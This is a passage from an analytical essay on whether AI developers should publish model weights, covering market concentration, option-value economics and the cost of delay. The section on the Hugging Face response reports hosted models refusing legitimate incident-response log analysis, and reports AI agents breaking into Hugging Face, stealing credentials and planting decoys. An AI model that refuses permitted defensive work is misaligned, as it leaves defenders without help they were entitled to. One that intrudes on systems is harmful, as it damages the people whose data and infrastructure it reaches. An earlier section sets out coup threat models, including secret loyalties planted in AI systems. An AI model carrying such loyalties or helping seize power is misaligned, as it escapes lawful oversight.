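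A very profitable company can pay for lobbying and political campaigns, hire former officials and provide much of the expertise that a regulator relies on. Economists use the term regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Cen and colleagues mention it as one of the fears raised by deals at the top of the AI industry, though their map does not show whether it is happening.

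A government may also come to depend on the company. In the same map, the US military and federal agencies are among the buyers furthest from the source, and they rely on models and infrastructure from other organisations. A government that used one company's AI to run its tax office and defend its networks might hesitate to break that company up. Mehta had a similar worry about the phone makers that relied on Google's payments.

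Governments can still give AI companies orders. Anthropic objected to the order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but obeyed it the same day. Although the order was a much simpler demand than a break-up, Anthropic's compliance suggests that the company was not beyond the government's control. Companies also lobby against one another. In July 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft campaigned for open weights while Anthropic declined to join them. Legislatures hear less of this disagreement as the number of independent companies falls, so concentration could gradually make them easier to capture.

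### When the power is political or military

Everything so far concerns power within a market. A company with 90% of the chatbot market could overcharge customers and keep rivals out for decades, but it would still have to comply if a court ordered it to sell half its business. Antitrust enforcement depends on working courts and on police and an army that answer to a lawful government. Some people fear that AI could let a small group seize the state, after which nobody could enforce an antitrust judgment against that group.

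*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policies, and their ability to refuse limits what a leader can do. AI systems that could do the same work would remove that limit. The paper is concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks.

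Davidson and colleagues identify three ways such systems would make a coup easier. Leaders could build an AI workforce that obeys only them. Someone who helps develop a system could give it a secret loyalty, which might be hard to detect when the army or a ministry later adopted the system. A few people could also keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves and use them to gain power before anyone else could counter them. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy, as Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* also explains.

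*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three routes to a coup: plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. It also discusses automated AI research as a risk factor, since a project that suddenly moved far ahead could have capabilities that no other part of society could match.

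Market concentration is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of this. A president might misuse AI bought in a competitive market, and a company could dominate office software without being able to control an army. But a few people can more easily get exclusive access to the best AI if only one company can build it.

A successful coup would defeat premise 3 completely, because no independent court or legislature would be left to correct anything. Both errors could then be permanent. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such a coup, but anyone who withholds a model because it might cause an unlikely catastrophe cannot ignore a coup just because it is unlikely.

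This doesn't mean developers should publish their weights. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. They also want governments to oversee these projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A developer could give a legislature, the courts and outside auditors access to its best system without publishing the weights.

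Publishing a model's weights might help a little, because researchers can test a published model more thoroughly than one they reach through a website, and might find a secret loyalty that the developer missed. But they would learn nothing about a different model that the army was using. Citizens who downloaded the best model would also struggle to resist a government that ran a million copies of it in its own data centres.

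### Seventeen changes of lead

There is little evidence so far that one developer has gained lasting control of the top of the market. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of general ability for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. It was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these 17, for 98 days.

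The leads also seem to have become smaller. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong discusses a chart on which the best model's lead over the rest shrank from 26% to 6%. If that is right, he argues, AI models are no longer a winner-takes-all business and are becoming more like a commodity. He suggests that the money will go to companies that can make models useful with a customer's own data.

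Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of lead, even one within the margin of error, so some leaders may have been tied. It also counts a change when a company's new model replaces its own earlier one. A later Epoch AI table also yields 17 changes. In eight of them, OpenAI replaced its own model, and in the other nine the lead moved between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Based on the release dates in the table, OpenAI held the top position for about four-fifths of the time between February 2024 and June 2026.

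A new model took the lead every seven weeks, but the same three companies built every leading model on the list, and none of them published the weights of those models. Epoch AI also reports that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average.

A market can therefore have frequent turnover and still be concentrated. If three companies each have a third of a market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 3 × (1/3)², or about 0.33, regardless of which company has the best product or how often that changes. American antitrust agencies multiply the index by 10,000, so this market would score about 3,333. Their 2023 merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

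But a concentrated market isn't always harmful. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, stresses that concentration may reflect efficient companies winning customers, and that whether it is harmful depends on where one draws the boundary of the market. Three companies that keep overtaking each other may well hold prices down and improve their products faster than ten companies under little competitive pressure. Frequent changes in which company leads are good evidence of rivalry among the leaders, but how often a newcomer joins them is better evidence of whether they are entrenched as a group.

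Another reason for caution about using this record to defend premise 3 is that all 17 changes happened while several developers were publishing capable models and investors were spending heavily on challengers. The record doesn't show what would have happened if every developer had withheld its weights, the situation where concentration would be most likely.

### Whether releasing weights disperses power

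The 2025 International AI Safety Report found that open weights are more likely to increase competition among application makers than among model developers. This makes sense because a startup that downloads a model can immediately build a product on it and change hosting companies if the price rises, but does not get the training data, researchers or data centres it would need to build the next model.

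Later evidence supports the first half of that finding. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 count by Hugging Face of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes research on one marketplace in which the share of open models depended on their price and ability relative to closed ones. Customers there evidently treat the two as alternatives, so an open model can take business from a closed one when it is cheap or good enough. Those customers may not represent the large companies that buy directly from developers.

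Releases have also changed who supplies open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face downloads to measure influence, and finds that the combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI has fallen steeply since 2022, while Chinese developers and developers with no company affiliation have gained. Influence among open models has become more dispersed, but the measure leaves out closed models, however large their market share. Downloads also don't measure how much anyone uses a model.

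The evidence on competition between frontier developers is weaker but not negligible. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within about five points of the best closed model on Epoch AI's index, scoring between the leading models of February and March. An open model can therefore put pressure on the leading developers without overtaking them, because they risk losing customers if they stop improving for a few months.

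Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI, because a few large companies still control most of the computing power, data and development tools. They accept that open models can be more transparent and easier to reuse and extend. They add that companies use vague claims of openness to influence policy in their own favour.

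Open weights can make some of those companies stronger. People who download a large model may rent machines from Amazon or Microsoft to run it, or buy chips from Nvidia. Alibaba gives away Qwen's weights and charges customers for hosting it. Nvidia's support for open weights in July 2026 was consistent with its commercial interest, since cheaper models can increase demand for the chips that run them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that value has already moved from models to other parts of the industry. If so, releasing weights could make models cheaper and more varied while leaving computing, the most concentrated layer, as concentrated as before.

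Widder and colleagues show that publishing a model's weights is not a complete remedy for market power, but it would be unreasonable to demand one. A hospital that can run its own model depends less on a single supplier, even if it bought the chips from Nvidia, because Nvidia cannot read the hospital's records, change the model overnight or withdraw it. The hospital gains some control over the model it uses, but not the ability to build the next one.

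### Why one release is not enough

If a released model soon becomes too weak to help attackers much, it probably also becomes too weak to compete with the best closed models. People who play down the risk of a release because it will soon be obsolete cannot consistently claim that the same release will restrain a monopoly for decades.

Kimi K3 shows how quickly open models could fall behind. It was about five points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index when it came out, and the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that pace continued and nobody published a better open model, K3 would be about 19 points behind after a year, roughly the gap between o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026).

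An old model keeps some value. If it can summarise a contract well enough today, it will still be able to in ten years, and nobody will be able to charge much more for that service than it costs to run the old model. The danger from a model that helps with pathogens lasts for the same reason. Harms and benefits both last when they depend on a fixed level of ability, but fade when they depend on keeping up with someone else.

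Release is hardest to justify when a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability but helps competition only while it keeps up with the leading models. If such a model could help someone cause a pandemic, the public would accept a permanent risk in exchange for perhaps a year of stronger competition. Releasing a model that mainly helps with hacking is easier to defend, since its danger and its competitive benefit may fade together.

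Rival releases weaken both the case for withholding a model and the case against it. If an equally good open model will appear in four months anyway, withholding one prevents little danger and delays the extra competition by only about four months. One developer withholding one model will therefore seldom entrench anyone. The risk of entrenchment comes from many developers withholding many models, or from a government that makes them all do so.

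Keeping power dispersed thus requires repeated releases, each close enough to the frontier to matter. A series of releases is also riskier than a single one. If each of ten releases adds an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe, the total chance is 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10%. Later releases might add less risk if defences improve, or more if the models become more capable. Someone who defends openness as a check on monopoly has to defend the whole series, not just today's model.

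No one can count on open releases continuing, either. OpenAI began as a non-profit that favoured openness but later kept its leading models closed, and the French company Mistral launched as an open-source laboratory but withheld its Mistral Large model in early 2024, as Chatham House recounts. In April 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* described Meta's commitment to open weights as undiminished, but that same month Meta introduced its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights. Companies sometimes move the other way, as OpenAI did when it added the open gpt-oss models in 2025.

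Developers publish model weights when it suits their business or their government, and either the developer or the government can later decide to stop. If the Chinese government used its proposed export controls to block the next few Chinese releases, people would keep the copies they had, but those copies would soon lose most of their value as a check on monopoly.

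## When an irreversible choice justifies waiting

Under premise 5, a developer or government should prefer a reversible error to an irreversible one unless the reversible one is much worse. Applying this premise requires estimating what reversibility is worth. Economists have had a method for this since the 1970s, when they began to study decisions about building on wild land that nobody could later restore. Their method supports waiting only under certain conditions, which people who appeal to irreversibility often leave out.

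### What an open choice is worth

Suppose a government can dam a wild valley now, or leave it alone and decide again in ten years, and nobody knows how much people will value the valley by then. If the government waits, it can still build the dam should people turn out not to care about the valley, but if it builds now, it can't restore the valley should they turn out to care a great deal. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, showed that a government in this position should be more reluctant to build than the average costs and benefits would suggest. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*.

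*Quasi-option value* is the extra value of keeping a choice open so that one can act on what one learns in the meantime. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a government that cares only about average outcomes should count it. According to the OECD, the idea applies only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

The mathematics is short. Let v be the net value of taking the irreversible step later, which depends on facts that nobody knows yet. If the government will learn nothing in the meantime, it can only go by the average of v, written E[v], and it will take the step if that average is positive. Waiting is then worth max(0, E[v]), the larger of zero and the average. If it will learn v first, it can take the step when v is positive and refuse when v is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(0, v)]. The quasi-option value is the difference:

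E[max(0, v)] − max(0, E[v]).

The value of the information gained by waiting can't be negative, but it is zero if nothing the government might learn would change its decision. Premise 4 therefore has to mean that people will learn more about the risks in time, and that whoever controls the weights will be willing to act on what they learn. For example, a company that has already promised its customers that it will publish a model gains nothing by testing it first.

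Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing decisions and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount built. The original result suits the decision to publish weights well, because that decision is close to all-or-nothing. A developer can't publish a third of a model.

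### A worked example

Suppose an open model would bring the public a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it in either period also causes harm of 300. These figures are invented.

Releasing the model now is worth 20 − 0.05 × 300, or 5. If the only alternative were never to release it, the developer should release it now.

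Now suppose the developer can wait for one period while a laboratory runs a perfect test. The model has a 95% chance of passing, in which case the public gets the second period's benefit of 10. If the model fails, the developer never publishes it. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 10, or 9.5, which is 4.5 more than immediate release, even though it gives up all of the first period's benefit.

All of that gain comes from the test. Without it, publishing in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the developer would never publish and waiting would be worth nothing. The quasi-option value is therefore 9.5, and the developer gives up an expected 5 to get it.

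The case for waiting also depends on release being irreversible. Suppose the developer could publish now, run the test after release and recall a model that failed, which would prevent half the harm. Releasing first would then be worth 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × (10 − 150), or 12, and would be better than waiting. But a popular model is practically impossible to recall, so the developer has to test it before release.

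The example also shows that the quasi-option value seldom changes the decision. If p is the probability of danger, release now is worth 20 − 300p and waiting is worth 10(1 − p), so waiting is better when p is above about 3.4%. But once p is above about 6.7%, immediate release does more harm than good on average, which is reason enough to reject it. For example, the expected harm alone justifies opposing the release of a model with a 20% chance of causing such harm. The option to wait therefore changes the decision only when p is between about 3.4% and 6.7%.

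### Where waiting stops being worthwhile

Waiting may also entrench a monopoly. In the example, waiting becomes the worse choice if it adds more than 4.5 in expected loss from entrenchment. If an entrenched monopoly would cause a public loss of 300, the same as the misuse, a delay that made one 1.5 percentage points more likely would cancel the whole advantage of waiting. A government that makes every developer wait could have that effect much more easily than one developer that withholds one model.

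Waiting can also be pointless if a rival publishes an equivalent, untested model at the end of the first period. The public would then get the second period's benefit of 10 and bear an expected harm of 15, a net value of −5, whatever the test showed. If the probability of this is r, the expected value of waiting is 9.5(1 − r) − 5r, which is less than 5 when r is above about 0.31.

The case for waiting depends on when the rival releases its model. If the release came halfway through the first period, the public would have lost only half of that period's benefit, and waiting would be the worse choice only if r were above about 0.47. But for a model well behind the frontier, a rival release can be very likely. If each period lasts a year and open equivalents arrive at random after four months on average, there is a 95% chance of one within the year. Waiting is then worth only about 2.6, so the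 developer should publish now or find a much quicker test.

Real tests also miss things. If the test catches a share s of dangerous models, each model it misses causes harm of 300 in exchange for a benefit of 10. Waiting is then worth

9.5 − 0.05 × 290 × (1 − s) = 9.5 − 14.5(1 − s),

which is less than 5 when s is below about 0.69. A developer can't easily find out whether its own test is that good, because there are few known cases of dangerous models to try it on.

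A dangerous model will be public by the second period if the test misses the danger or a rival releases the model. Waiting is better only if s(1 − r), the chance that a dangerous model stays unpublished, is above 0.69. If the test catches 85% of dangerous models and there is a 20% chance that a rival will publish, that chance is 0.68, which is slightly too low.

Premise 2, that a developer can always release later, raises a different problem. A developer that can publish after a successful test may not do so, perhaps because selling hosted access is very profitable or because a cautious regulator keeps asking for another study. If the chance that a safe model gets published is k, waiting is worth 9.5k, so k has to be above about 53% for waiting to be the better choice. A test that wrongly fails too many safe models reduces the value of waiting in the same way. Economists who write about wild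 valleys can usually assume that one government decides both whether to wait and whether to develop the valley later. With AI models, the public depends on a company to release the model after waiting, and the company may gain more by not releasing it.

The test must also finish while the model is still useful. If it took both periods, waiting would be worth nothing. Waiting breaks even if the test takes about one and a half periods, so the developer of a model with two useful years would need the result within about eighteen months.

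Some people want to delay release to prepare rather than to learn, including Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose stockpiling protective equipment. Suppose there is no test, but defenders use the first period to reduce the harm a dangerous model could do. Releasing in the second period is then better than releasing now only if they reduce the harm from 300 to below 100. A reduction that large is more realistic for software flaws than for an engineered disease.

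Each of these conditions is fairly easy to meet by itself. But suppose the test catches 90% of dangerous models, there is a 10% chance of a rival release, the developer has an 85% chance of publishing a model that passes, and waiting adds an expected entrenchment loss of 1. With only one of these changes, waiting would still be worth at least 8, but together they reduce its value to about 4.7, which makes immediate release slightly better.

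These thresholds are for a model that is only narrowly worth releasing. If the harm were 3,000 instead of 300, releasing now would be worth −130. Waiting would be worse than releasing now only if it added an expected entrenchment loss of about 140, the test missed more than about 93% of dangerous models, or the chance that a rival was going to publish anyway was above about 93%. Any argument for waiting that rests on irreversibility is therefore easily overturned in close cases and hardly needed in extreme ones.

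### When both choices are hard to undo

Climate economists have spent decades studying decisions in which both acting and waiting can have irreversible consequences. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that the two kinds of irreversibility have opposite implications for when to act. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to do little harm, which is a reason to wait.

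*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) developed the theory of this tension. People who expect to learn more later may want to emit less now to avoid permanent damage, or spend less now on pollution controls that could prove useless. If all the costs of cutting emissions are recoverable, faster learning leads to lower initial emissions, as the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry would suggest. According to Pindyck, Kolstad finds that when some of the costs are unrecoverable, uncertainty can either raise or lower early emissions.

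Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the standard conditions that would guarantee the irreversibility effect. In a working-paper version, they ran such a model with numerical values and found the opposite effect for most of them, so that the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions *less* today.

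The meaning of irreversibility in this kind of model helps explain that result. A government can't have negative emissions, so it can't take back gases already in the air. This limit matters only if the government would later want to go below zero. If it learns that warming is severe and can still respond well enough by cutting emissions sharply from then on, the limit doesn't constrain it. Because it can respond later, it can do less now.

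Similarly, nobody can withdraw the copies of a published model, but this closes off a valuable choice only if people would later want to withdraw them and have no good alternative. Patching may be a good alternative if the model finds software flaws, but there is hardly any alternative if it helps someone make a pathogen.

Economists disagree about how common the exceptions are. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention if people's attitudes to risk meet certain conditions. Narain and colleagues think such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that genuine exceptions are unusual. One arises when a saver cares much more about steady spending from year to year than about the total.

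To defend the effect, however, Narain and colleagues have to settle which choice leaves more room for later ones, which isn't always obvious. They consider a company that must buy its machines before it knows what price its product will fetch, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the company keeps more freedom by buying few machines, because it can still produce a lot by hiring. If workers can't easily replace machines, it keeps more freedom by buying many.

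With open weights, it is just as unclear which choice preserves more freedom. Withholding a model keeps open the choice of what to do with it, but publishing it may preserve a market with several suppliers, any one of which a government can regulate without fear of losing the service. Both choices may therefore have quasi-option value. If a test shows that a withheld model is dangerous, the developer can keep withholding it. But if the delay reveals that a monopoly is forming, that information is useful only if somebody can still stop the monopoly. This condition is premise 3, and evidence from antitrust suggests that it often isn't met.

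Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, accepts in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that it can be worth giving something up to keep options open. But he argues that precautions may cause irreversible losses of their own, so a principle that forbids irreversible harm may also count against those precautions. He had argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strongest precautionary principles are paralysing, because every course of action carries risks, including doing nothing.

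In the simplest version of Pindyck's model, a government decides when to pay a large, unrecoverable cost to end an emission permanently, while the damage from pollution fluctuates unpredictably. Uncertainty raises the level of damage at which the government should act. If the discount rate is 4% and damage has no trend but fluctuates by about 20% a year, the government should wait until the damage is twice what an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require. A precaution that nobody can undo therefore has to meet a higher standard, just as an irreversible development does. This would count against a permanent ban on open weights much more than against a delay that expires automatically.

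### Learning while time passes

Two economic models deal with how quickly a society should adopt a risky new technology such as AI. They appeared after more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed a letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause training the largest AI models for six months. The economist Daron Acemoglu signed the letter, according to a guest feature in Business & Finance.

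Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster occurs, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable that technology has become, and some of these sectors can't switch back to the old one.

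Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster. If one is coming, it arrives at random, at rate λ. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come. If the starting probability of a disaster is 20% and the average wait is twenty years, the probability falls to about 8% after twenty years without one and about 3% after forty.

When the damage exceeds what the new technology produces, a sector should switch only if

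extra output now > μ × λ × η × L.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the discounted loss from being stuck. The sectors with the least potential for damage should switch first. As μ falls and the technology improves, more should follow, slowly at first and then faster under most conditions.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20% initial probability of disaster, an average wait of twenty years, a one-half chance of being stuck, and damage of between one and five times the sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, the best plan takes about forty years to reach every sector, compared with almost sixty if the new technology grows at 3.8%.

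It can make sense to adopt a better technology more slowly, partly because the damage it could do grows with its capabilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years of delay give up a smaller share of it. This result depends on the damage being large, and in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

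For open weights, the most important assumption is that people learn at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. A laboratory can find out whether a model will explain how to culture a virus. But if a developer keeps its weights private, a year without misuse is weak evidence about what attackers would do with them after release, because nobody outside the company could use them.

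The policy they recommend is also more gradual than withholding. Low-risk sectors adopt the technology first, and the government keeps it out of high-risk sectors until it has a better safety record, an approach they call a regulatory sandbox. A government can restrict use by sector when access is hosted, but not when the weights are published. Their model therefore supports spreading AI gradually through controlled access more than it supports keeping AI out of use.

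Acemoglu and Lensman also show that private companies adopt a technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights is likewise biased toward publishing too soon, since it would not bear most of the harm from misuse. But a developer that earns its money from hosted access is also biased toward withholding, because it profits from the market concentration that withholding may cause. Their model leaves this out, though they name market structure as a subject for future work and advise caution about their conclusions.

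### Learning from use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the case for waiting depends heavily on how we assume people learn about AI's harms. If they can discover those harms only by using AI, waiting also delays the discovery.

In his model a planner chooses how widely to allow AI in the first of two periods, from x = 0 (no use) to x = 1 (full use). Full use brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The planner puts the probability of harm at μ. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x, so the planner learns nothing without use and everything with full use.

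If the planner can reverse the decision, full use is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is a discount factor that makes the second period count slightly less. Take b = 10, d = 40 and δ = 0.9, figures invented for illustration, and a 30% chance of harm. The first period loses 2 on average. But in the 70% of cases where no harm appears, the planner continues and gains 10, which adds 6.3 after discounting. Full use is worth 4.3 in total, and the planner should accept the early loss as the price of finding out.

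The conclusion changes if the planner can't reverse early use. As long as a first period without signs of harm would be enough to justify full use in the second, the expected value of starting at x is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first term is the ordinary expected value. The second is the value of learning from use. It contains x(1 − x) because there must be some use to observe, and what is learned can affect only use that is still uncommitted. The value of learning is greatest when x is one half.

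The prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner more careful and a pessimistic one more willing to experiment. With the same figures and no learning, the planner would allow full use if the probability of harm was below 25% and no use if it was above. With learning, the planner should start at about 53% of full use if they put the probability at 24%, and at about 47% if they put it at 26%.

Gans compares this with "lab learning", his term for what Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period use relative to a planner who cannot learn.

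| How people learn | Planner can reverse early use | Planner can't reverse early use |
|---|---|---|
| From use | More use | Less if optimistic; more if pessimistic, provided that learning could change the later decision |
| In the laboratory | No change | Less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

So the two models don't contradict each other. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the information comes with time, while Gans mostly assumes that it comes from use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both assumptions in one model. Gans thinks laboratories are good at finding direct effects, as in drug testing, but not at predicting what happens once people change their behaviour in response to a technology. On that view, a laboratory should be able to judge whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, but it will have much more difficulty judging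 whether a hacking model helps defenders more than attackers when both have it.

The term x(1 − x) weakens the case for publishing sooner that supporters of open weights might draw from Gans. Publication lets anyone use the model for anything, so it is close to x = 1, where the value of learning is zero. People will learn a great deal about the model after its release, but too late to help the developer decide whether to release it. What they learn may still improve the decision about the next model. This is a good reason to publish models that are unlikely to be dangerous, which academics can then study, but a poor reason to publish the first model with a worrying new ability.

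Sometimes people can learn from using a technology in a way they can undo. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* argues that either raising or lowering emissions would help scientists find out what causes global warming, but that lowering them is the better experiment because raising them is irreversible. Hosted access is the nearest AI equivalent to lowering emissions, though it doesn't show the developer what people would do with a copy whose safeguards they could remove. The developer can simulate some of this by training the model for misuse, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss, but a small team will not think of everything that thousands of strangers would try.

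### What premise 5 can validly say

These arguments can justify waiting even when publishing a model now would do more good than harm on average, but they don't support a general rule that the reversible error is safer. A developer should wait if it expects to learn something that could change its decision, and if the benefit of that information outweighs the disadvantages of delay. Those disadvantages include any lasting concentration and the chance that a rival publishes first.

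Anyone who asks for a delay on these grounds should be able to say what the test is, roughly when it will finish, and what result would lead to publication. It isn't enough that people may understand the risks better in future, because that will be just as true next year. A developer that keeps waiting for better evidence until its model is obsolete has in effect withheld it permanently, whatever premise 2 allows in principle.

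Irreversibility also tends to get confused with severity in premise 5. Sunstein treats irreversible harm and catastrophic harm as separate grounds for precaution. Suppose someone thinks a disaster is worse than its average harm suggests, and counts the harm in the worked example as 450 instead of 300. Immediate release is then worth 20 − 22.5, or −2.5, so they should reject it whether or not a test is coming. That's a reasonable position on something like a pandemic, but it is based on how bad the harm would be, so it applies equally to a catastrophic monopoly.

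Irreversibility can also be double counted. The harm from a dangerous release may be so large partly because published copies are permanent, and attackers can go on using them for decades. If the figure of 300 already includes those decades, they shouldn't be counted again as a cost of irreversibility. Beyond that harm, irreversibility adds the quasi-option value, which is zero if nobody will learn anything useful while waiting.

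## What is lost while release is deferred

In the worked example, delaying a model's release by one period for testing deprived the public of a benefit of 10. Supporters of open weights reply that such figures understate the loss, because the public can never recover some of the benefits. Whether they are right depends on what people would have done with the model during the delay and what they can use instead.

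### Late benefits and lost ones

Deferring release delays some benefits without otherwise reducing them. Suppose a museum wants to use an open model to translate its archive, a job worth $100,000 whenever it gets done. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a year's delay costs the museum about $5,000. Other benefits last only while a model is current. If a model would save a clinic an hour of paperwork a day for two years before something better replaces it, and its developer withholds it for the first year, the clinic permanently loses half of those hours.

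However, the clinic loses only the value that the withheld model would add over the next best option, which might be an older open model or hosted access to the withheld model itself. Marginal risk is also measured against the next best option.

Deferring release can delay research or prevent it altogether. A doctoral student who can't examine a model's weights this year will choose another topic and may never return to the first. A method for controlling AI may come too late if companies have already deployed the systems it was meant for. Timing matters for defence too, because a software team gains little by finding a flaw in June if criminals used it in April.

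Delay can also have effects that continue after the release. A company that adopts a hosted model because no good open one exists yet may later find it too costly to switch.

### How much money open models save

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of the money at stake. It uses data from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models and handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. The data cover May to September 2025 and include each model's price and how many tokens (units of text, each roughly a word) it processed each day.

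That summer, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones cost 23 cents. A closed model has one seller, or a few that charge the same price, while 16 companies hosted the open model DeepSeek-V3 and competed for its users. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science, but customers still sent about 80% of their tokens, and 96% of their money, to closed models.

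Nagle and Yue then simulated what customers could have saved. For each closed model in each week from June to August, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark, and moved all the closed model's traffic to it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming, and cost 18 cents per million tokens against $2. In their middle estimate, total spending fell by about 71%. Applied to an estimated 2025 market of $35.1 billion, this gives a saving of $24.8 billion. With other estimates of the market's size and other rules for choosing the replacement model, the saving ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

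The $24.8 billion figure measures what customers in the simulation could have saved by using open models that were already public, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the cost of withholding weights. Customers who ignore a cheaper, better model this year may well ignore another next year. Eastwood writes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the figure also leaves out the cost of switching. Benchmarks may miss things customers are willing to pay for, such as reliability or a supplier they can hold responsible. Customers could also have made some of the same savings by moving to a newer closed model.

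Another calculation in the paper is closer to the cost of withholding open models. Nagle and Yue supposed that, without open models, each user of one would have had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Those users would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more across the whole 2025 market, or 1% to 3.5% of all spending.

This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that closed models' prices would have stayed the same without open rivals. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that each major open release led to measurable price cuts by closed competitors. If closed models would otherwise have cost 5% more, their customers would have paid roughly an extra $1.7 billion, more than the whole direct saving. The estimate also omits models that people run on their own machines, fine-tuned versions, and what researchers learn from the weights. But it covers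 the loss of every open model for a year. If one developer withholds one model for four months, its would-be users still have all the others and lose only a small fraction of these amounts.

By 2026 open models had overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter by volume, but closed models still received much of the spending. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had only about 12% of the tokens but roughly half of the spending. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that Kimi K3, a new open model, was priced similarly to leading closed models and had no clear economic advantage over them after accounting for its speed and token use. Still, some American firms have saved money by moving work to cheaper Chinese models.

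### The Hugging Face response

Defenders may lose more than money if they have to wait for a model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they used a malicious dataset to run code on its servers, collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the response team used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruders had done, which credentials they had touched and which actions were decoys. The team first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

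The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the attacker's data and the credentials in the log never left its systems. The analysis took hours, and the team says it would usually take days. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 only about four weeks earlier. If Z.ai had waited until the autumn, the model would have come too late for the July investigation, and the team would have had to try an older open model, persuade a host to relax its safeguards, or do more of the work by hand.

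One incident can't show how often this happens. Commey points out that nobody made a matched comparison with other models, so it is unknown how much GLM-5.2 contributed, how often hosts refuse such work or how quickly they would grant an exception. The case also provides no evidence about what attackers do with published weights, since OpenAI's agents didn't need them. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

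That model need not be public. Commey suggests that defenders could keep a private copy they have vetted in advance, or that hosts could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked. Either might have worked for Hugging Face, which is well known and has its own computing hardware. A small organisation unknown to developers would find it harder to get such access. But publication doesn't guarantee access either, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, and few hospitals have that many.

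### When attack is faster than defence

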